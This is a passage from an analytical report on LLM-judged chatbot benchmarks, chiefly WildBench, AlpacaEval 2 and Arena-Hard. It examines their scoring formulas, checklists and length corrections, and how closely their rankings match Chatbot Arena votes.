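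### The task mix and what people ask chatbots

Lin and colleagues sort the tasks into twelve categories, such as coding, editing, role play and advice, and merge these into five groups for their leaderboard. On the leaderboard of 1 September 2024, each model has a WB-Score for each group and an overall score. The overall scores fit a weighted average in which coding counts 1.25, reasoning and planning 1.25, maths and data analysis 1, information and advice 0.75, and creative tasks 0.5. For GPT-4o, in that order:

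$$\frac{1.25 \times 60.5 + 1.25 \times 60.2 + 1 \times 57.3 + 0.75 \times 58.6 + 0.5 \times 59.1}{4.75} = 59.3$$

The same weights reproduce the published overall scores of Llama 3 70B (47.8) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (30.0). Lin and colleagues describe the WB-Score in their documentation as the average over all 1,024 examples, so a reader would not expect it to be weighted this way.

The best available comparison with ordinary use is the study by Chatterji and colleagues, economists at OpenAI and two universities. They had a language model classify messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, sampled from May 2024 to June 2025, without any person reading them. To check the classifier, they compared its decisions with human ones on conversations from WildChat. Two kinds of request are defined similarly enough in both sources to compare:

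| Kind of request | Weight in WildBench's overall score | Share of ChatGPT messages |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 26% | 4.2% |
| Maths and data analysis | 21% | 3.4% |

Together they make up 47% of the WildBench score and under 8% of what people sent to ChatGPT. By mid-2025 about 77% of ChatGPT use was practical guidance (29%), seeking information (24%) or writing (24%). These topics don't match WildBench's groups exactly, since a request for a training plan could count as advice or as planning. But WildBench gives only 16% of the weight to information and advice, and 11% to the creative group, which also covers editing. About two thirds of ChatGPT writing requests were to edit text the user had supplied, for example by correcting, translating or summarising it.

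The mismatch depends on the group of users. Chatterji and colleagues studied only ChatGPT's consumer plans, where 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work. They contrast their coding figure with that of an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude, which found that 33% of work-related conversations involved coding. They also suggest that programmers had moved from ChatGPT to dedicated coding tools. WildBench's weights may therefore suit a software team fairly well but a typical ChatGPT user poorly.

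The weights can change which model looks better. In September 2024 Claude 3 Haiku had a higher overall score than Cohere's Command R+:

| Group | Claude 3 Haiku | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|
| Information and advice | 45.3 | 49.2 |
| Creative tasks | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| Reasoning and planning | 41.3 | 41.9 |
| Coding | 37.0 | 28.4 |
| Maths and data analysis | 31.4 | 23.5 |
| **Overall** | **38.9** | **36.8** |

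Someone who wanted help with letters and everyday questions would have done better with Command R+, according to the same judge. For that user, the group scores are more informative than the overall score.

### How the checklists work

One WildBench user asked for an essay on the effect of the G20 summit on the global economy, trade and development, and on the role of young people in shaping the future. The essay had to be over 1,200 words, "beautiful and poetic", with an extensive vocabulary, plenty of factual and empirical data, and some references to ancient Indian history. Two readers could easily disagree about which of two such essays is better if one cares about the poetry and the other about the data.

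To give the judge a fixed standard, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus write questions for each task. They combined the two models' questions into a checklist of 5 to 10, so that it would not depend on one model's idea of a good answer, and then reviewed the checklists by hand. For the G20 essay, they print six of the questions, which ask whether the essay

- has more than 1,200 words
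- uses beautiful, poetic language and an extensive vocabulary
- includes a significant amount of factual and empirical data on the summit's effects
- refers to the role of young people
- includes ancient Indian historical references
- has a clear and logical structure.

The first five turn the user's own demands into yes-or-no questions. The models added the last, which is reasonable. The checklist also helps with the problem of length. This user asked for a long essay, so rewarding length is justified here in a way it wouldn't be for a question about gift wrapping.

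None of the six questions is about whether the data are true, so an essay full of invented trade figures could pass them all. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) gives an example with a similar problem, in which a user asks for a table, based on credible sources, comparing the growth of the digital economy in Hungary and Indonesia. The one checklist question printed there is whether the answer includes such a table. The instructions do tell the judge not to limit itself to the checklist, and the grading scale mentions factual errors. But the judge has to spot an invented figure from its own knowledge, which is hardest in the cases where the user also needs help.

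A checklist makes a verdict easier to examine. The judge writes its analysis before grading, so a developer who sees a low grade can find out whether, for example, an essay was too short or ignored young people. AlpacaEval 2's single-token verdicts come with no explanation.

To test whether checklists make the scores more accurate, Lin and colleagues removed them from the judge's prompt and compared the resulting WB-Scores with Arena ratings. The Pearson correlation over all models was 0.905 without checklists and 0.925 with them, a small gain. However, the paper's main results table gives 0.940 for what should be the same quantity as the 0.925. A different set of models or a second run of the judge might explain the discrepancy. The difference of 0.015 is nearly as large as the 0.020 gain from checklists, and the main table covers only 14 models, so one or two of them could produce a difference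 of that size. Checklists may well improve the judge, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do.

### WB-Score: one grade per answer

For the WB-Score, GPT-4 Turbo sees the conversation, the tested model's answer and the checklist. It writes an analysis, lists the answer's strengths and weaknesses, and then gives a grade from 1 to 10. Lin and colleagues subtract 5 from each grade $S$, because they regard 5 as borderline acceptable, and double the result:

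$$S' = (S - 5) \times 2$$

A grade of 5 becomes 0, and a 10 stays at 10. No model can score more than 10 on this scale, yet GPT-4o's WB-Score in the main results is 65.3. The published figures only make sense if the leaderboard multiplies the result by another ten, a step missing from the formula in both the paper and the documentation. The grades then correspond to these scores:

| Grade | Meaning for the judge | Leaderboard score |
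|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Very poor, makes no sense | −80 to −60 |
| 3–4 | Poor, no meaningful help with the problem | −40 to −20 |
| 5–6 | Fair, but with issues such as factual errors or missing information | 0 to 20 |
| 7–8 | Good, but could be improved | 40 to 60 |
| 9–10 | Perfect | 80 to 100 |

Dividing the score by 20 and adding 5 gives the average grade. GPT-4o's 65.3 is an average of 8.27 out of 10, a little better than "good". The lowest score in the same table, 6.2 for Google's small Gemma 2B, is an average of 5.31. All the listed models therefore fall within three points of each other on the judge's scale, which rescaling stretches to 59. Lin and colleagues write that rescaling helps to differentiate models. It makes the gaps easier to see, but it enlarges the judge's errors by the same factor and leaves every ranking and correlation unchanged.

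(The prompt printed in the paper contains a slip. Its description of grades 3 and 4 has lost the word "not", so a poor answer "does help" the user. The judge probably gets the idea from the word "poor".)

Scores from different versions of the leaderboard are not comparable, even for the same model:

| Model | Main results | September 2024 leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.4 | 47.8 |
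| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.1 | 30.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.6 | 8.3 |

The group weights may explain part of the drop for weak models, which did worst at coding and maths. They can't explain GPT-4o's drop, because its best group score in September was 60.5, so no weighting could bring it to 65.3. Most likely, the judge model or its prompt changed between the two sets of scores. A developer's reported WB-Score of 60 therefore means very little unless the comparison models were graded the same way.

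Grading a full run takes about ten minutes and costs $5. Comparing a model with three baselines costs three to four times as much.

### WB-Reward: comparisons with three baselines

For WB-Reward, the judge compares the tested model's answer with a baseline's. It can choose among five verdicts, though the prompt asks it to declare ties only sparingly:

| Verdict on the tested model's answer | Reward |
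|---|---|
| Much better | +1 |
| Slightly better | +0.5 |
| Tie | 0 |
| Slightly worse | −0.5 |
| Much worse | −1 |

The model's reward against that baseline is the average over all tasks, multiplied by 100. If the judge found every answer slightly better than the baseline's, the reward would be 50.

The three baselines are GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B, which were a strong, a middling and a weak model in 2024. GPT-4o's rewards against them were 1.5, 46.3 and 59.3, and its overall WB-Reward is their average:

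$$\frac{1.5 + 46.3 + 59.3}{3} = \frac{107.1}{3} = 35.7$$

On average, the judge rated GPT-4o about as good as GPT-4 Turbo, just short of "slightly better" than Haiku, and somewhat more than "slightly better" than Llama 2. The overall score of 35.7 can't be interpreted this directly because it compares GPT-4o with an average of the three, which isn't a model anyone could use.

These are some of the results without any correction for length:

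| Model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama 2 70B | WB-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 46.3 | 59.3 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 45.3 | 58.4 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | −19.0 | 31.9 | 50.2 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −20.4 | 34.3 | 46.3 | 20.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −46.9 | 0 | 21.4 | −8.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | −56.9 | −23.6 | 0 | −26.8 |
| Gemma 7B | −78.4 | −55.8 | −36.8 | −57.0 |
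| Gemma 2B | −87.8 | −73.6 | −60.8 | −74.1 |

Lin and colleagues use three baselines because results against a single one can be noisy and biased. Three baselines also separate models across a wider range of ability, because a baseline separates models best when it is about as good as they are. In the table, GPT-4o is 20.5 points ahead of Llama 3 70B when both face GPT-4 Turbo, but only 9.1 points ahead when both face Llama 2, which they both beat easily. The two Gemma models are 9.4 points apart against GPT-4 Turbo and 24 points apart against Llama 2. AlpacaEval 2 has only one baseline. WildBench's three covered the whole range in 2024, but a model clearly better than GPT-4 Turbo is now above all of them.

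The table also shows roughly how consistent the judge is. GPT-4 Turbo's reward against Haiku is 45.3, and Haiku's against GPT-4 Turbo is −46.9. If the judge were perfectly consistent and the answers were the same, the two numbers would differ only in sign. Their magnitudes differ by 1.6 points, and those for the other two pairs of baselines differ by 1.5 and 2.2. GPT-4o's 1.5-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo is no larger than these discrepancies, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o was better.

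Close rankings can also depend on the metric. Llama 3 70B is slightly ahead of Claude 3 Opus by WB-Reward, but Opus is ahead by WB-Score, 63.1 to 60.4. Both metrics use the same tasks and checklists. Even within WB-Reward, Llama does better than Opus against two of the baselines but worse against Haiku.

WB-Reward's five verdicts distinguish clear wins from narrow ones, but how much each verdict counts is a judgment call. One much worse answer cancels out two slightly better ones. That weighting might suit someone polishing an email, but a programmer who loses an afternoon to a badly broken script would probably want a much worse answer to count for more.

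### The length rule

To counter the judge's preference for longer answers, Lin and colleagues added a rule to WB-Reward that turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is more than $K$ characters longer than the losing one. For example, suppose $K = 500$ and the judge slightly prefers the tested model's answer. The model's reward falls from +0.5 to 0 if its answer is 600 characters longer than the baseline's, but stays at +0.5 if it is 400 characters longer. The rule also applies when the baseline wins slightly with an answer more than $K$ characters longer, which raises the tested model's reward from −0.5 to 0.

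The rule is much simpler than AlpacaEval 2's regression, and anyone can check its effect on a single comparison. But its threshold is abrupt, so a slight win counts in full when the winning answer is 499 characters longer and not at all when it is 501 characters longer. Verdicts of "much better" are exempt. The exemption makes sense if large differences reflect real quality, but a judge biased toward longer answers could also rate a slight win as "much better". WB-Score has no such rule because it rates a single answer, with no second answer to compare for length.

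Lin and colleagues tried thresholds of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 characters, as well as no rule, and chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation with human judgements. Across all models, the rule raised the Pearson correlation with Arena ratings only slightly, from 0.973 to 0.976.

Visitors to the leaderboard can set $K$ themselves. Lin and colleagues suggest a smaller value for users who like concise answers, provided they "do not prioritize correlating perfectly" with the Arena's general ranking. With this advice, Lin and colleagues concede that the setting that best predicts the average voter's preferences may be wrong for a particular user. AlpacaEval 2 applies a uniform length correction, so its users don't have this choice.

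Lin and colleagues argue that WildBench is robust to length bias. They point out that Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B write answers of almost the same average length (2,965 and 2,983 characters) but rank 33rd and 5th out of 40. Yi-1.5-6B, a small model, writes the fourth-longest answers but ranks only 29th. These cases show that length alone doesn't earn a high rank. They don't rule out a moderate bias, because Llama 3 is so much better than Llama 2 that even a biased judge would notice. A proper test would change an answer's length while keeping its content the same.

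### Updates and use since 2024

Lin and colleagues presented WildBench as a "dynamic" benchmark that they would update regularly with new conversations. They released the first version in March 2024 and the second in May 2024, but the updates seem to have stopped after that. In November 2025 their documentation still described the second version and listed Gemma 2 and Qwen2 72B as waiting to be tested, although both had already appeared on the leaderboard in September 2024. The second version's leaderboard was still running in March 2026, but the first version's archived leaderboard, Ai2's *WildBench-V1-legacy*, showed only an error message by September 2025.

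Regular updates would have mattered, because what people ask changes quickly. Chatterji and colleagues report that in the year to July 2025, after WildBench's tasks were collected, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT use, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Requests involving images or other media rose from 2% to just over 7%.

By September 2024, the leaderboard had switched to ranking models by WB-Elo, which the project's technical note *WB-Elo Computation* describes. Comparing 50 models directly with each other would have cost about $18,000, so the method derives the comparisons from existing WB-Scores. A model wins a task if its score is at least 3 points higher than the other model's, and any smaller difference is a tie. These results update the models' ratings as in chess.

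In WB-Elo, a model that already has a Chatbot Arena rating starts with that rating, and every other model starts at 1,000. WB-Elo is therefore partly based on Arena votes, which would explain some of any agreement between the two. That is reasonable for estimating where a new model would stand in the Arena, which is the note's aim, but it means WB-Elo can't serve as independent evidence that WildBench matches human votes. A model's rank also depends on the metric. Athene-70B had the highest WB-Score on the September leaderboard, 59.5, but it was ninth by WB-Elo and thirteenth after a correction for length.

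The most prominent outside use of WildBench has been in HELM, a testing framework from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). In March 2025, CRFM made WildBench the dialogue test in a new general leaderboard, alongside four tests covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. HELM uses 1,000 of the 1,024 tasks and only the WB-Score, and it rescales grades from 1–10 to 0–1. An average grade of 8.27 would be 0.81 on HELM's scale and 65.3 on WildBench's own.

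HELM also replaced the judge with three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and averages their grades. Stanford CRFM explains that each judge may favour models similar to itself, and that if one returns a malformed grade, the other two can fill in. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, found that the choice hardly affected the ranking, and recommended a single judge to save money. The two positions are compatible, since a bias too small to reorder models of very different strength can still change the order of closely matched ones.

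Of the 22 models in HELM's first results, DeepSeek v3 did best on WildBench but came third on the average of all five tests, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini led mainly because of its score in competition mathematics. Claude did best on the two multiple-choice exams, so someone choosing a chatbot by exam results would have picked it over DeepSeek.

HELM also weakens one of WildBench's safeguards. Lin and colleagues had arranged to keep their tasks out of the public WildChat data so that developers would not train on them by accident, but HELM publishes every prompt it uses, including nearly all of WildBench's tasks. Lin and colleagues also released a public set themselves. Newer models may therefore have seen the tasks in training, which would raise their scores without making them more useful to people with other requests.

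The documentation for Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* framework still lists WildBench among its tests, but HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. In August 2026 a database kept by Stanford's AIMS Lab classified WildBench as not yet saturated, meaning that models had not reached the top of its scale. But GPT-4o already averaged 8.27 out of 10 from the judge in the main results of 2024, which left less than two points for later models to gain. The scores from 2024 and early 2025 can't show whether that is enough to separate the strongest models of late 2026.

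## How closely the scores match Chatbot Arena rankings

The WildBench and AlpacaEval 2 papers both report a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena. These figures are correct for the models tested, but they don't show how well either benchmark matches the Arena in general. WildBench's figure is based on six models and AlpacaEval 2's on 38, and on other sets of models, AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate has had correlations between 0.75 and 0.92.

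### The developers' own figures

Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval with the Arena on 38 models. The raw win rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the Arena ratings, and length control raised it to 0.98. The typical error in a model's rank fell from almost four places to a little over two. They checked whether this gain could be luck with a bootstrap, which redraws the sample at random many times and recalculates the correlations each time. The p-value was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. Length control probably improved the match, but 38 models weren't enough to be sure.

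Lin and colleagues used the 14 models that had an Arena rating as well as scores on WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an LLM judge. Their reference was the Arena's ranking for hard English prompts on 20 May 2024. They also calculated correlations for the top six models alone:

| Score | Pearson, top 6 | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward (no length rule) | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
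| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval 2, LC | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| Average answer length | 0.472 | 0.554 | 0.376 |

WB-Reward leads in every column. WB-Score, the cheaper metric and the one HELM adopted, beats both rival benchmarks only among the top six models. Over all 14 models, its Spearman correlation is lower than those of Arena-Hard and the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Lin and colleagues argue that the top models matter most because future models will have to compete with them. That priority is sensible, but it means their main claim rests on six models, the smallest sample they tested.

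Length control unexpectedly lowered AlpacaEval 2's Spearman correlation on these 14 models, from 0.960 to 0.924. Two models account for almost all of the drop. Llama 3 8B ranked sixth by raw win rate, the same as in the Arena, but length control moved it down to ninth. Qwen1.5 72B ranked seventh in the Arena but fourth by raw win rate, and length control moved it up to third. The sample doesn't include the long-winded open models that length control was meant to address, so there was less to correct.

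### What six models can show

Fisher's transformation gives a rough idea of how uncertain a correlation is. It converts $r$ into a number $z$ whose standard error depends only on the number of models $n$:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For WB-Reward, $r = 0.984$ gives $z = 2.41$, and six models give a standard error of $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.577$. The 95% interval for $z$ is $2.41 \pm 1.96 \times 0.577$, or 1.28 to 3.54, which converts back to correlations of about 0.86 to 0.998. The same calculation for Arena-Hard's 0.909 gives an interval of about 0.37 to 0.99. Six models are too few to show whether Arena-Hard matches the Arena loosely or almost perfectly. AlpacaEval's 0.98, based on 38 models, has an interval of roughly 0.96 to 0.99.

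The gap between WB-Reward and Arena-Hard could easily be chance. Both benchmarks scored the same six models, so a paired test can detect smaller differences than checking whether their intervals overlap. Williams's test, which is designed for this situation, gives a p-value of about 0.18.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because Fisher's formula treats the models as independent, and the six include two versions of Claude 3 and two of Llama 3. Scores within a model family tend to be correlated, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, resample whole families instead of single models.

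The choice of exactly six models also matters a great deal. The sixth, Llama 3 8B, had an Arena rating of 1144. The seventh was Qwen1.5 72B, with 1143. Adding it to the calculation, using the scores that Lin and colleagues published, changes the picture:

| Score | Pearson, top 6 | Pearson, top 7 |
|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward | 0.984 | 0.915 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.862 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.888 |
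| AlpacaEval 2, LC | 0.892 | 0.788 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.865 | 0.822 |

WB-Reward still comes first, but it loses most of its lead over Arena-Hard, and WB-Score drops below Arena-Hard. Qwen does better on all five scores than it did with voters, so a cut-off that narrowly excludes it makes all five appear to match voters more closely, and helps WildBench more than Arena-Hard. There is no sign that Lin and colleagues chose the cut-off for this reason. With so few models, any cut-off could have skewed the comparison.

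### Arena-Hard and its developers' test

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 500 difficult Chatbot Arena prompts. They grouped 200,000 prompts into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities, along with topics that scored poorly on average, and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. According to Lin and colleagues, coding and debugging make up over 57% of the tasks.

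Arena-Hard's judge first writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the answers in a different order each time. A run costs about $20, twice as much as AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard has an advantage in predicting Arena ratings because its test requests come from Arena visitors.

Li and colleagues tested it on 20 top Arena models from April 2024 that were also on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. They compared the scores with two versions of the Arena ranking, one from all English votes and one from hard English prompts with style control, an adjustment for length and formatting. These are the Spearman correlations:

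| Benchmark | All English votes | Hard prompts, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.932 | 0.949 |
| AlpacaEval 2, LC | 0.919 | 0.881 |
| MT-Bench | 0.899 | 0.907 |

MT-Bench is the set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues used. The benchmark scores are the same in both columns. Changing the reference ranking widened Arena-Hard's lead over AlpacaEval 2 from 0.013 to 0.068 and put MT-Bench ahead of AlpacaEval 2. Arena-Hard reaches its advertised correlation of 0.986 only when style control is applied to its own scores as well.

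Li and colleagues also measured how confidently each benchmark's ranking agrees with the Arena's, which a Spearman correlation doesn't account for. For every pair of models, a benchmark got 1 point if it and the Arena both confidently ranked the pair in the same order, −1 if they confidently ranked it in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking was uncertain. MT-Bench averaged only 27%, compared with 83% for AlpacaEval 2 and 91% for Arena-Hard. MT-Bench's overall ranking roughly matched the Arena's, but its scores were too noisy to establish most models' places.

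### Later tests by other groups

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Arena*, proposed a benchmark in which models debate each other before a committee of models. They compared it with older benchmarks on nine models. AlpacaEval 2's LC win rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.821 with the English Arena ranking, and Arena-Hard's was 0.857.

These figures probably don't cover all nine models. The Spearman formula can't produce 0.821 with nine models and no ties, but it can with seven. Some models most likely had no published scores on the older benchmarks, which would mean the comparison used different sets of models for different benchmarks.

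When Zhao and colleagues added six newer models, AlpacaEval 2's correlation with Chatbot Arena fell to 0.763 and Arena-Hard's fell to 0.454. The Arena-Hard figure is hard to believe. All six models also appear, at least by name, in a larger test where Arena-Hard did well, so a problem with the scores seems more likely than a real drop in agreement.

In that larger test, from November 2025, Liu and colleagues compared the scores of 23 models with the Arena's ranking of 18 April 2025, both with and without style control. They also included IFEval, a set of 541 requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. IFEval uses no LLM judge and does not measure whether an answer is interesting, helpful or true.

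| Benchmark | Spearman, style-controlled ranking | Spearman, unadjusted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (lenient marking) | 0.919 | 0.893 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.761 | 0.839 |
| AlpacaEval 2, LC | 0.746 | 0.815 |

AlpacaEval 2 did clearly worse than on its developers' 38 models. A correlation of 0.746 means that the typical model was almost five places out, in a list of only 23. Length control again failed to help. The individual scores show what went wrong:

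| Model | Arena rank | AlpacaEval 2, LC | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 17 | 55.4 | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 46.5 | 75.5 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 | 39.2 | 65.7 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41 | 57.0 | 80.2 | 89.3 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 73 | 48.7 | 59.2 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 44.9 | 40.5 | 75.4 |

AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled (LC) win rate ranked Gemma 2 9B above Llama 3.1 405B, a model 45 times its size that Arena voters ranked 52 places higher. It also ranked Qwen 2 72B above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Arena-Hard and IFEval put both pairs in the same order as Arena voters did, but all three benchmarks ranked Gemini 1.5 Flash above GPT-4o, the reverse of the Arena order.

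Strong models tend to be better at most things, including following precise instructions, so many tests of ability will produce a similar ranking. That is a simpler explanation for IFEval's high correlation with the Arena than the idea that counting words measures user preferences better than GPT-4's judgments do. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark measures what voters care about. IFEval does seem to add something that AlpacaEval 2 lacks, though. When Liu and colleagues averaged each model's ranks on the two benchmarks, the correlation rose to 0.925 with the style-controlled ranking and 0.950 with the unadjusted one, higher than either benchmark reached alone.

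### Why the figures differ

The LC win rate has the longest record. These are its Spearman correlations with the Arena in all of the tests above:

| Models | Arena ranking | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | early 2024 | 0.98 |
| 20 | English, April 2024 | 0.919 |
| the same 20 | hard English prompts, style-controlled | 0.881 |
| 14 | hard English prompts, May 2024 | 0.924 |
| 9 (probably 7) | English, 2024 | 0.821 |
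| 15 | English, 2024 | 0.763 |
| 23 | April 2025 | 0.815 |
| the same 23 | April 2025, style-controlled | 0.746 |

The range of model strength probably matters most. If a benchmark's errors are typically equivalent to 30 Arena points, it will put models in the right order when they are 100 points apart, but not when they are 10 points apart. When Liu and colleagues' set of 23 models is narrowed to the twelve that voters ranked highest, the correlation with the style-controlled ranking falls from 0.746 to 0.34 for the LC win rate, from 0.905 to 0.62 for Arena-Hard, and from 0.919 to about 0.5 for IFEval. With twelve models, a correlation of 0.34 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

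Liu and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks matched Arena rankings less closely than at their release because newer, stronger models are harder to rank. The result for the top twelve fits that explanation. But their sample also included weak models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 2 2B, which should have made ranking easier, and Arena-Hard and IFEval ranked the same 23 models reasonably well. So AlpacaEval 2 probably had a problem of its own, perhaps because some newer models had learned to write the kind of answer its judge scores highly.

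**The choice of models** can favour one benchmark even when the range stays the same, as happened with Qwen1.5 72B in the WildBench comparison. In the papers that introduced LC AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, WildBench and Auto-Arena, the new benchmark always matched the Chatbot Arena rankings best. This can happen without bad faith, because developers adjust a benchmark until it works on the models they have, as Lin and colleagues did with the threshold for their length rule, and then report how well it works on those same models.

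The correlations also depend on which version of the Arena ranking is used, because the ranking varies with the date, the language, the kind of prompt and any adjustment for style. For the 23 models, switching from the unadjusted ranking to the style-controlled one lowered the LC win rate's correlation by 0.07 and raised IFEval's by 0.03, which put IFEval's correlation above Arena-Hard's.

Which benchmark tracks Chatbot Arena more closely can also depend on the correlation measure. Across WildBench's 14 models, the LC win rate has a higher Pearson correlation with Arena than Arena-Hard does (0.951 to 0.925) but a lower Spearman correlation (0.924 to 0.965).

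### Separating the requests from the judge

When Arena-Hard does better than AlpacaEval 2, the reason could be its requests, its judge's instructions or its five-point scale. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, varied these parts one at a time. They had no new benchmark to promote, which makes their results especially useful. They took existing answers from 18 models to both sets of requests, had various judges evaluate them, and compared the resulting rankings with the Arena of 30 July 2024. Some of the Spearman correlations were:

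| Judge | Type of verdict | AlpacaEval's requests | Arena-Hard's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Better or worse | 0.911 | 0.938 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five-point comparison | 0.818 | 0.946 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Grade for one answer | 0.849 | 0.946 |
| GPT-4o | Better or worse | 0.884 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4o | Five-point comparison | 0.662 | 0.922 |
| GPT-4o | Grade for one answer | 0.854 | 0.963 |
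| Llama 3.1 70B | Better or worse | 0.901 | 0.934 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Five-point comparison | 0.503 | 0.841 |

Arena-Hard's requests give the better match in every row. Gao and colleagues say this always happens, but their full results include a few exceptions, mostly with weaker judges. AlpacaEval's simple choice between two answers works well, so its weakness is mainly in its requests. But with a strong judge and a simple choice, the requests make a difference of only 0.03 to 0.06.

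An experiment by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared 250 challenging prompts with 250 random ones, all from WildChat, the source of WildBench's tasks. Scores on the challenging prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.915 with the Arena, compared with only 0.455 for the random prompts. Noise can't fully explain the low figure, because the random prompts still separated 76% of model pairs with confidence. If the goal is to predict Arena ratings, this result supports WildBench's decision to drop easy tasks. The result is also a little troubling, because the random prompts were closer to what people had actually asked.

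Gao and colleagues found that five-point comparisons usually did worse than a simple choice, especially with weaker judges. This matters for WildBench because WB-Reward also uses five verdicts. They didn't test WildBench itself, though, and its verdicts may work better because its judge has a checklist and writes an analysis first.

A benchmark's published correlation with Chatbot Arena applies only to the judge model used, because changing the judge can have a large effect. On Arena-Hard's own setup, Li and colleagues got correlations of 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, 0.932 with GPT-4 Turbo, 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.705 with Llama 3 70B. Combining the two best judges gave 0.965.

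The choice of baseline model also affects the match with the Arena, though less obviously. Lin and colleagues got their best correlations with Claude 3 Haiku, the middle of their three baselines in strength. Gao and colleagues found that, with most strong judges, the match got worse as the baseline got stronger. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), which tested the choice of baseline with 22 models and five judges, concluded that mediocre models make better baselines. AlpacaEval 2 instead adopted GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of its time.

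### A test of WildBench from 2026

The best recent evidence for WildBench comes from *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected human ratings of ten models in its own arena. WildBench scores had a correlation of 0.95 with these ratings, the highest of any benchmark compared. The second highest was Arena-Hard's, at 0.85. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, and WildBench's is well above that. The 95% confidence interval from Fisher's formula is about 0.80 to 0.99 for WildBench and about 0.47 to 0.96 for Arena-Hard.

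This test is independent, with different voters and newer models, so it is stronger evidence than another calculation on the 2024 models. But the median length of a model's answers also had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, so a benchmark that only rewarded long answers would have passed too. Ten models are too few to tell how much of WildBench's 0.95 correlation comes from length.

### Closely matched models

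Developers and buyers mostly need to compare models of similar strength. Gao and colleagues tested this harder case using only pairs of models with similar Arena ratings. They excluded pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped, so voters clearly preferred one model in each remaining pair.

The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, essentially the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For almost every combination of request set and judge, tau fell sharply as the gap between the models shrank. With AlpacaEval's requests and GPT-4o as judge, it dropped by 0.25 for models about 40 Arena points apart, which means about one more pair in eight was in the wrong order.

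The leading models of 2026 are closer together than Qwen1.5 72B and an early GPT-4 were, at roughly 40 points apart. In June, six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had ratings between 1471 and 1498 (*LivingArena*, 2026). Voters would be expected to choose the highest-rated of the six over the lowest-rated only 54% of the time. The correlations from 2024 don't show whether AlpacaEval 2 or WildBench can rank such closely rated models correctly.

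Versions of a single model can be closer still. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compares nine versions of a Llama model at each of three sizes. At each size, the versions differ only in their settings for DPO, a common preference optimisation method. At two of the sizes, AlpacaEval's ranking of the nine broadly agreed with those of three other chat evaluations, including Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. At 8 billion parameters, it correlated negatively with all three, between −0.17 and −0.42, though those three still agreed strongly with each other.

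Nine versions are too few to show that AlpacaEval ranked them backwards, and there are no human votes to show which ranking was right. The paper suggests that AlpacaEval's single-token verdicts may make it more sensitive to details of the prompt. A developer who used AlpacaEval to pick the best 8B version could easily have chosen one that the other three evaluations ranked near the bottom.

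## What LLM judges reward

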